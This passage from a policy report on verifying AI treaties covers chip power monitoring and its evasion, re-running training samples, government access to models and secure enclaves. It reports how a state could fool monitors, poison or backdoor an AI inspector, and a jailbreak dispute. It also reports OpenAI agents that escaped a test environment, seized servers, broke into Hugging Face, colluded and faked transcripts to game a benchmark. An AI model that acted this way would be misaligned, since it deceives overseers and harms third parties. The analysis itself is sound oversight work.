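The classifiers above learn to recognize training from examples, which should preferably cover every way an operator might disguise it. Scher and Thiergart also described an alternative, in which the verifier records the state's declared work and later flags anything that differs from those recordings.

Kimpson tested this second approach on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings from a probe that measures electric current. The declared work consisted of idling, reading prompts and generating answers. A program that had learned only from recordings of this work scored each five-second stretch by how much it differed from the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the stretches in separate recordings of declared work exceeded it. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches exceeded the threshold.

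The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds of the start. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The study's count of detections includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm from an earlier episode was still on. The monitor had never learned from an example of training, disguised or not.

The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for only 0.475. The rule of three, which gave the upper limit for the failed break-ins, works for hours as well as attempts. Since there were no false alarms during inference, the true rate there is below 3 ÷ 0.475, or about six an hour, with 95% confidence. A monitor that gave six false alarms an hour would be useless, and a much longer test is needed to rule that out.

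The method depends on the reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on the state's own chips. Kimpson found that faulty recordings can cause two very different kinds of failure:

- In a loud failure, the recordings leave out some declared work, so the monitor treats it as suspicious. When they included only the generation of answers, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. The verifier would notice this at once.
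- In a silent failure, something in the recordings raises the threshold or teaches the program that training is normal. The monitor then stays quiet during hidden training and during declared work, so it appears to be working perfectly.

The monitor can fail silently even when no one cheats. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings that taught the program but kept it in those that set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. A state could also cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the inspectors record. The threshold is the score that 5% of the recorded stretches exceed, so if training makes up about 5% of the recording, the threshold rises to the scores that training produces. Adding 18 stretches of training to 340 of declared work was enough to make the monitor miss the best-hidden run.

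One safeguard is to test the monitor on known training, but that training has to be as hard to spot as the training the verifier fears. Testing on openly conducted training exposed the monitor with the faulty idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of it. The same test did not expose the monitor with the 18 added stretches, which still flagged more than 99% of open training while missing the hidden kind. Inspectors also have to be sure what the chips are doing during the recordings. They would need to record on several days, because a monitor based on recordings from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

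A classifier's alarm means that the chip appears to be training, while an alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something the state did not declare, which could be a weather simulation. Kimpson compares the monitor's alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards.

Classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar lawful work too. Kimpson tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier. The version trained on examples of disguised training labelled all the declared prompt-reading as training. The version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4% of the prompt-reading but missed the best-hidden run completely. A classifier that Kimpson trained on the monitored chip, with examples of both declared work and training, did nearly as well as the monitor. Familiarity with the chip and its lawful work may therefore matter more than the choice between the two approaches.

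Learning the declared work has a practical advantage under a treaty based on declarations, because the state has to explain any departure from its declaration, whether or not training caused it. But Kimpson's declaration covered only three activities of one small model. A commercial data centre may serve dozens of models to millions of people and change them every few weeks, and nobody has tested how many recordings it would take to learn that work.

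### Re-running samples of a declared run

Sensors can suggest that a chip is training, but they do not show which model it is training or on what data. If the state has declared a training run, the verifier can check the declaration by repeating part of the run. This idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a system with three parts. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model it held in memory. The developer would keep a full record of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

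Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read their saved fingerprints, and ask for the training record that explains each one. Suppose a state uses 5,000 of its 100,000 chips, or 5%, for a secret run. By the same calculation as for the 60 failed break-ins, a random sample of 60 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 5,000.

The state could explain that chip's fingerprint only by forging a record of a permitted run. To rule out forgery, inspectors would repeat parts of the recorded training and check whether they get the same model.

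Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. It might also prove nothing because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points produce different but equally valid models. Short stretches are much easier to check. As in the record-sampling scheme described earlier, the state first commits to fingerprints of its intermediate models and data. The verifier then loads one of these models into a secure computer, repeats the next few training steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the state's record.

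The verifier needs to repeat only a small fraction of the training run. Suppose the declared run of 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the first example had 100,000 steps. If the verifier repeats 300 random steps and all of them match, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the steps are false. This takes 0.3% of the original compute, or about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 chips of the same kind could perform in under four days.

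The numerical noise described earlier can still cause a mismatch when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, so an honest state and an honest verifier can end up with slightly different models, as *OVIG* (2026) notes.

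Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this difficulty for one model. They work at Gensyn, which develops software for training AI across many computers. They fixed the order of every sum, the source of every random number and the order of the training data. Where types of chip handle very small numbers differently, they made all of them behave like the least capable one. As a result, anyone can repeat any step of the training on a single ordinary computer and get a result that is identical to the last bit. Fixing the order of sums slows the calculation somewhat. The model has 1.61 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the 200-billion-parameter example, and the company published all the model's data and code, which a state would not do.

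*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It takes a quick fingerprint of the model after every training step and repeats only a few steps, chosen at random. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower. Liu and Sharma designed the method for checking scientific claims, and its fast version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with disguised software on the trainer's own computer. This may be a reasonable assumption for academics, but a government with skilled hackers would probably be able to tamper with the software.

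Sampling is better at confirming the size of a run than at finding small alterations. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few items of data are enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and a check of 300 steps in 100,000 would very likely miss the steps that used them. This hardly matters for a compute cap, because breaking the cap takes a great deal of extra computation. A treaty that forbade certain training data would require checking every step.

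### What else the chips could have done

Even a perfect match shows only that the declared training took place. The same chips might have trained something else at other times. To detect this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps record fingerprints of all the traffic. The verifier later selects some fingerprints at random and asks the state to produce the data behind them and show that declared work accounts for it. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 such requests would expose at least one with 96% probability, however much traffic there was.

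Glass splitters in the cables would let each side check the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. The splitters would make it hard to send the finished model out through the cables, but they would not prevent secret training. Nobody has built the device yet. Its designers expect a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months.

Baker and colleagues also considered taps inside the data centre, which would show more of what the chips are doing. Tapping the connections between a chip and its memory would be very difficult because they carry terabytes a second. The connections between servers carry about a tenth of that or less and are easier to modify, but tapping them would reveal less.

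Another way is to compare the energy that the chips used with the energy that the declared work should have taken. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues worked out why this leaves so much room for hidden work. The energy needed for one operation depends on the data and on the number format, so the verifier knows the cost of the declared work only within a range. A cheat can run the declared work cheaply, claim that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else:

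hidden work ≤ (uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about background power) ÷ (lowest energy cost of hidden work)

On an Nvidia A100 chip, each operation in a common format uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the most efficient hidden operations use 0.51. The worst case comes when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. The uncertainty about energy per operation then leaves room for hidden work equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90 of the chip's capacity. The verifier also knows the background power only to within 41 watts, which adds another 0.26. Together, these mean the meter alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. The 41% from the earlier section is what the researchers achieved when they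 actually tried to cheat.

By re-running the declared work, the verifier could measure how much energy it takes. This cuts the limit from 116% to 34%, but only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which affects energy use. No method of reading the clock speed without trusting the operator is ready for use, and without the clock speed the limit stays at about 100%. The further reduction to 5.9% assumes that the hidden work resembles two types of AI calculation that the researchers measured, and that the chip stays busy throughout.

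### How the methods compare with institutes' work

AI institutes already use some of the same experimental methods, but on models rather than data centres. The table pairs each technique with the closest institute work described in earlier sections.

| Method | Question it answers | What the verifier needs | Closest current work by institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter for the whole site | Is a large training run under way? | Its own meter, and examples of honest work | None; developers tell institutes which model to test |
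| Classifier for single chips | Is this chip training? | A probe on the chip, or counters that nobody can forge | AISI's auditing game, which also tested detectors against a team that hid things |
| Monitor that knows the declared work | Is this chip doing anything undeclared? | Supervised recordings of all declared work | Comparing suspect models with one known to be benign |
| Re-running samples | Did the declared training produce this model? | Training code, data, intermediate models and a secure computer | Repeating one another's tests in the Network's joint exercises |

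The last comparison shows how much the institutes would have to change their practice. A verifier that re-runs training has to match a result almost exactly, so it could not accept gaps like those in the Network's first mathematics test. It also needs access to the developer's training data and unfinished models, which is much more sensitive than access to a finished model. The power studies depend on expertise in electrical engineering and signal processing that capability evaluations do not need.

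### From one chip to a country

None of the power studies has yet used a real training run in a working data centre. The facility study relied on simulations, including a model of inference that the researchers made themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp's results, like Kimpson's, come from single H200s provided by the same British engineering firm, Amodo.

Larger trials have started. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. It also describes a testbed that the start-up Lucid Computing runs on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the testbed's test plan, tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. This would give much better evidence than developers' tests of their own devices. Both descriptions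 come from the companies doing the work, and neither includes results.

The people building these systems largely agree on the general design. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, reports that about 40 researchers and others at a Berkeley workshop settled on a rough plan. The state declares its work, and the verifier checks it with devices added to existing data centres and a secure computer from which very little information can leave. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of money and skilled people. He also found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties, which is a problem because equipment that only one side has examined will be hard to install in the other side's data centres.

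None of this equipment can monitor undeclared data centres. Shavit proposed tracking every chip from the factory, but hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023. Many lacked the security features his scheme needs, and some were in places unknown to any government. A verifier could hope to detect only training runs too large for those chips, and that minimum size rises with each chip that goes missing.

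## The access governments have had to models, and the access verification needs

To check a declared training run, a verifier would need meters in the data centre, records from the chips, and the developer's code, data and intermediate models. Governments already have some access to AI developers' work, but nearly all of it is to finished models. Outside the European Union, this access also depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026, the White House interrupted access for one of its closest allies.

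### US agreements and the June 2026 order

NIST announced the first US testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). In May 2026 CAISI, as the US institute is now called, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

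Developers frequently remove or weaken a model's safeguards before giving it to CAISI. A public model may refuse to write an attack that it could write, which would hide the ability evaluators want to measure. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow work in classified facilities and further assessment after release.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on early access to models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. A draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial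 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and the order does not authorise any compulsory licence.

Thirty days gives evaluators some time for elicitation, but they would see a nearly finished model and not the training that produced it. The secrecy would be a bigger problem under a treaty, because a rival state could not check a threshold that the NSA sets with classified tests. Publication has become harder in general. The Asia Society noted that officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its evaluation reports.

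The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for this access in early August and declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In October, the same author wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

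### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used a much stronger power, applying export controls to two versions of a model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The controls barred every foreign national from using either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known use of US export controls of its kind. The trade publication Capacity reported that the government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause voluntarily.

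The dispute was about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The government acted on a separate report, in which Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

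Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

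As conditions of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the commerce secretary described by the German broadcaster DW. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic also committed to giving officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing power for the tests.

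It is unclear whether American access is still voluntary. Just Security, a legal journal, argued in June that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a statute. The Center for American Progress article argues, in effect, that the administration got one anyway. It notes that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners on 26 June at the government's request, and that Axios reported official approval for a wider launch on 8 July. The article makes a good case about releases, but the evidence about testing is weaker. Anthropic had already let the government test its models, so the episode does not show what would happen to a developer that refused.

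Thousands of hours of testing did not prevent a dispute over one short report, partly because, as Anthropic noted, governments have no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. A treaty would have to set such standards before anyone made an accusation. The Commerce Department had legal authority over Anthropic, an American company, but an international verifier would have only the powers the inspected state had accepted.

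### Access in Britain, the EU and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal right to test a model. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with the two leading American developers as voluntary. Cooperation can still be close. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact between the company's staff and the British and American testers during critical phases. AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch. It can also publish some of its findings, such as its April evaluation of the hacking abilities of an early version of Mythos.

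This access failed on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, although comparable US bodies had access. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

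On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all, and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). If the United States hesitates to show a new model to Britain, it is unlikely to show one to Chinese inspectors unless a treaty obliges it to.

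The EU is the exception because its AI Office can demand access by law. Its powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists these powers by article of the AI Act. The office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Access under Article 92 can include source code, and the Act has no equivalent of the American 30-day limit.

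A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU can also restrict the model's sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Officials must protect trade secrets, which limits what they can publish.

The office began with formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Before it had these powers, the EU had to negotiate for access. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

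Even the EU's powers would not be enough to verify a treaty. They apply to companies that want to sell in Europe, so a foreign developer could avoid them by giving up that market, and a government laboratory that sells nothing would have no reason to comply. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a rival state would particularly want to check those systems.

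Australia has neither the EU's powers nor Britain's record of testing. Anthropic has promised Australia joint evaluations, and the American, British and Japanese institutes are to take part, according to the Lowy Institute essay. But no Australian AI law would require the company to continue if it changed its mind.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, is a closer parallel to a treaty, though it covers companies and not states. It requires developers to disclose how they manage risks and empowers government bodies to check those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the same division of labour that treaties use, in which one party declares and another verifies.

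### A ladder of access

The table lists eight kinds of access, ordered roughly from inspecting the finished model to inspecting the organisation and buildings behind it. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors most of them. They also note that outside evaluators usually work under individual contracts whose terms rarely become public, so institutes may have had somewhat more access than the published record shows.

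| Access | What institutes have had | What a treaty verifier could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Routine, often before release | Whether a named model shows a forbidden ability |
| Versions without safeguards | Frequent at CAISI | Whether refusals were hiding the ability |
| Fine-tuning | On open models | Whether the model was underperforming |
| Weights and internal activity | On open models | Whether two copies are the same model; possible signs of deception |
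| Training logs and data | Documents, which the EU can demand | Whether the declared run produced the model, and how much compute it took |
| Compute accounts | Figures for single models, which the EU can demand | Whether the declared chips did other large-scale work |
| Staff interviews | Talks with staff whom the developer assigns | Whether anyone knows of an undeclared run or site |
| Physical inspection | None in any published arrangement | Whether the declared chips and meters are really there; what a suspect building contains |

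Institutes are well established on the first two rungs. Access on the next two depends on whether a model is open or closed. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) explains that outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its owner controls, whereas anyone can download an open model's weights and run, fine-tune or inspect it. Fine-tuning worked best in the AISI auditing game, which used open models. An institute needs the owner's permission to fine-tune a leading closed model, and NIST's announcement of CAISI's agreements does not mention fine-tuning.

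On the fifth and sixth rungs, institutes have had documents at most. The AI Act requires developers to record a model's training compute, training time and energy use, along with information about its training data, and the AI Office can ask for these records. They resemble a treaty declaration, but inspectors could not use documents alone to re-run samples of the training or check the total compute against the chips.

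A verifier would need the right to choose whom it interviews. Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, and they can explain how a model works or why a test crashed. But a company trying to hide a training run would keep anyone who knew about it away from the evaluators. Witnesses would also need protection from their employer and possibly their government. The EU has set up a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies, which provides some of that protection inside Europe.

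A verifier may need some kinds of access in the table without needing the ones before them. If a treaty limits what models can do, the verifier needs the first four kinds for every model it tests, plus some way to find the models it hasn't tested. If the treaty caps compute, the verifier can skip those four and doesn't have to query the model at all. Its inspectors instead need training records, readings from the chips and a visit to the building that houses them. Under a hybrid treaty that requires large models to be tested, the verifier would need nearly every kind of access in the table.

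The institutes' experience is therefore most useful for capability limits and the testing half of a hybrid treaty. They have had almost no access relevant to verifying a compute cap.

### What full access to one model leaves out

Better access to a model brings an institute closer to verifying treaty claims about that model's abilities, but not necessarily other claims. Even the model's weights, for example, do not establish how much compute its developer used to train it.

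The earlier example had 200 billion parameters, and an inspector with the weights could count them. The compute for training is about 6ND, however, and D, the number of tokens the model was trained on, is not stored in the file. Two possible histories would give:

- 10 trillion tokens: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- 100 trillion tokens: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The first run is well under the hypothetical treaty's cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the second exceeds it. Both runs produce a model file of the same size. The second model would probably score higher on tests, but so would a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of better data. Only the training records or the chips can show whether a run exceeded the cap.

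Weights are even less useful for finding a second model. They would look the same whether or not such a model existed, and they don't list the state's chips. The one partial exception is a declared model distilled from a hidden one. Its training data would include text that the hidden model wrote, which inspectors might notice. But a careful state would declare a model unconnected to the secret project.

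Something similar happened by accident in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office's powers took effect only in August. Even a regulator with the power to demand access to models would find it hard to use that power on a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

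### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Deep access is also risky for the party that grants it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a leading commercial model cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so its owner has good reason to restrict access to the weights even among its own employees. Governments also have national security reasons to restrict access. Anyone who copied the weights would get the model for almost nothing, and some inspectors from a rival state would have a strong incentive to try. A leak could also defeat the treaty's purpose by giving a second country the dangerous model that the treaty was meant to control.

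Evaluators also have secrets, since leaked questions can spoil a test or help an attacker. Both sides therefore want a test in which neither sees the other's material.

The simplest way to protect a developer's secrets is to have inspectors work in the developer's building, on machines that stay there, and leave with notes that both sides have reviewed. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Companies already give this sort of access to financial auditors, potential buyers and firms that test their security, and arms control inspectors have a version called managed access. The method is ready for ordinary audits. Between rival states, however, a nondisclosure agreement would deter nobody, because no court would enforce it against a foreign intelligence officer, so the host would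 have to rely on searches, escorts and bans on personal devices.

IFP recommends that US agencies write guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and test those guidelines in a government facility. It also wants industry and government to build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. Either project would give inspectors and hosts somewhere to practise before a treaty depended on them.

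Secure enclaves, which use the sealed chip environments described earlier, protect both sides' secrets without putting a foreign inspector in the room. Two pilots show their progress so far. The first, the pilot by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic mentioned earlier, was a small biology test on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied an open model in place of its own, so the pilot showed that the procedure worked but put nothing valuable at risk.

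In August 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unpublished questions. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Each side submitted its code and files and approved what would run in an enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or the answers.

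The pilot is real progress, but it was easier than a treaty inspection would be. The model was lightweight and well behind the best models of 2026. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, which a friendly institute may accept but a rival state would not. The testers received only the model's answers to their questions, which is the lowest level of access. An enclave makes that level safer for both sides but does not give the evaluator deeper access.

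NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation, and the security company Irregular has published a design with Anthropic for running models in hardware that protects their weights. Enclaves are therefore close to routine use between a developer and an institute that trust each other's basic honesty, but they are not yet ready for states that might attack the chips.

An AI inspector could read material that no human outsider may see. The two states would agree on a model to act as inspector and on a precise question, such as whether the training logs contain a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. They would load the inspector and the logs into a sealed machine, let the inspector read everything, release only its "yes" or "no" answer, and then erase the machine. Brundage and colleagues mention AI-run analysis as a way to handle information too sensitive to share directly.

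Yes-or-no answers limit how much can leak. Each carries at most one bit of information, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle the weights out this way. Smaller secrets are more exposed, because twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish between 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. That might be enough to reveal an important setting in a training method. The states would have to approve each question, cap the number of questions, and release the answers at fixed times, because the timing of an answer can also carry information.

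The AI inspector itself poses harder problems. The inspected state could plant text in its logs that misleads the model, much as hackers already do with AI agents that read web pages. The inspector's builder could also have trained it to give a false answer when its input contains a secret phrase. To guard against such hidden training, the two states could build the inspector together from published data and repeat every step of the training, as Gensyn's OPEN-1B project allows. But a model as small as OPEN-1B would be poor at evaluating a leading developer's code. AI inspectors remain a proposal, much less mature than enclaves or on-site work.

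## Testing before release compared with monitoring during use

A test examines a model only as it is at the time, however much access the evaluator has. The developer may later train it further, give it new tools, run more copies or let more people use it. Monitoring models during use can catch problems that appear only then. But monitoring that starts at public release comes too late for models that developers use internally first or never release, as OpenAI's agents demonstrated in the summer of 2026.

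### What can change after a test

Further training can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face for its technical report on the incident. As the run went on, agents probed systems outside their tasks more often, partly because the training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the site's interface did not allow. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time, and earned the reward. A test early in that run would have understated how often the finished model did such things.

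The software around a model can matter just as much. OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise systems outside their assigned hacking task. Using the tools and instructions from its commercial coding product could reduce the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the sparse instructions OpenAI uses for research models. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a reassuring product test may reveal little about how the same model behaves in a laboratory.

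A developer can also remove safeguards without changing the model's weights. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, is a public product with filters against dangerous hacking requests, but OpenAI had switched them off for the test, as developers often do for CAISI. Wider access can also invalidate a finding. A judgement that Mythos 5 was safe for a few partners to use would not hold if the group grew or somebody stole the model.

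Running more copies can make a rare event likely. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. An evaluator who runs 60 agents would see an escape only about 0.6% of the time. If a developer runs 20,000 agents with independent chances, the probability that at least one gets out is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

One escape may be enough if that agent can tell the others how it got out. Agents can also leave behind things that later agents can use. On 19 July a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left on a server and used them to regain administrator access. A test in a clean environment would not have given the model that opportunity.

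### The July break-in

OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a specified software flaw. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all the agents could fetch software from one shared server. During training in May, agents had already discovered that they could leave notes for one another on that server.

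| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared server | An internal team saw this at around the same time |
| 26 June | Took administrator control of the server | An alert the next day; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Staff found the takeover on 5 July, closed the server and added protections; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
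| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Monitoring did not alert the researchers running the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Still no alert |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert; the next day staff linked the agents to the break-in |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. It found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the internal team had seen agents reach the internet.

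Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the company's monitoring was inadequate. Better monitoring would have solved only part of the problem, because in June the on-call staff traced an alert to agents using a server as a message board and still let the run continue. A verifier would need rules about which alerts require work to stop, and someone with the authority to stop it.

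Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. Together, the agents achieved things that METR thought a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some ruined their own chances of completing a task to gather information for the others. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this cooperation.

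About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an institute that tests models shortly before release would not have received it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model either. A treaty would have the same gap if its duties began at release. To close it, the parties would have to count internal use and test runs as deployment, and perhaps monitor training too.

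### What investigators could reconstruct

METR read the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they could fool it. Network records would have shown the intrusion but not this motive. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers, but within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They wanted to fool the scoring program because they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained their answers.

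METR had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, and covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the missing transcripts had disappeared when the agents' environments reset.

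The agents had also developed a way to falsify records by appearing to run one command while running another, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained these fakes. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained enough control to edit or delete its messages, though METR thought it unlikely that they had done so.

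The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so METR used AI agents to analyse them. This cost about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that they had lied. Rival states would presumably insist on analysing such records with their own models.

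OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with METR. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the takeover of its own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR could not query the main model. OpenAI first supplied about 285 selected transcripts, then a larger set after METR pointed out gaps. The larger set led METR to revise its account significantly.

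METR praised this cooperation as an excellent precedent. It also acknowledged that it had made some decisions about the report partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. That may be a sensible compromise for a body that depends on invitations, but a treaty verifier would need to choose its own records and dates and control its own wording. Even a member of Congress, US Representative Greg Casar, complained to OpenAI that it had not released the logs he had asked for.

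### Three months to report a breach

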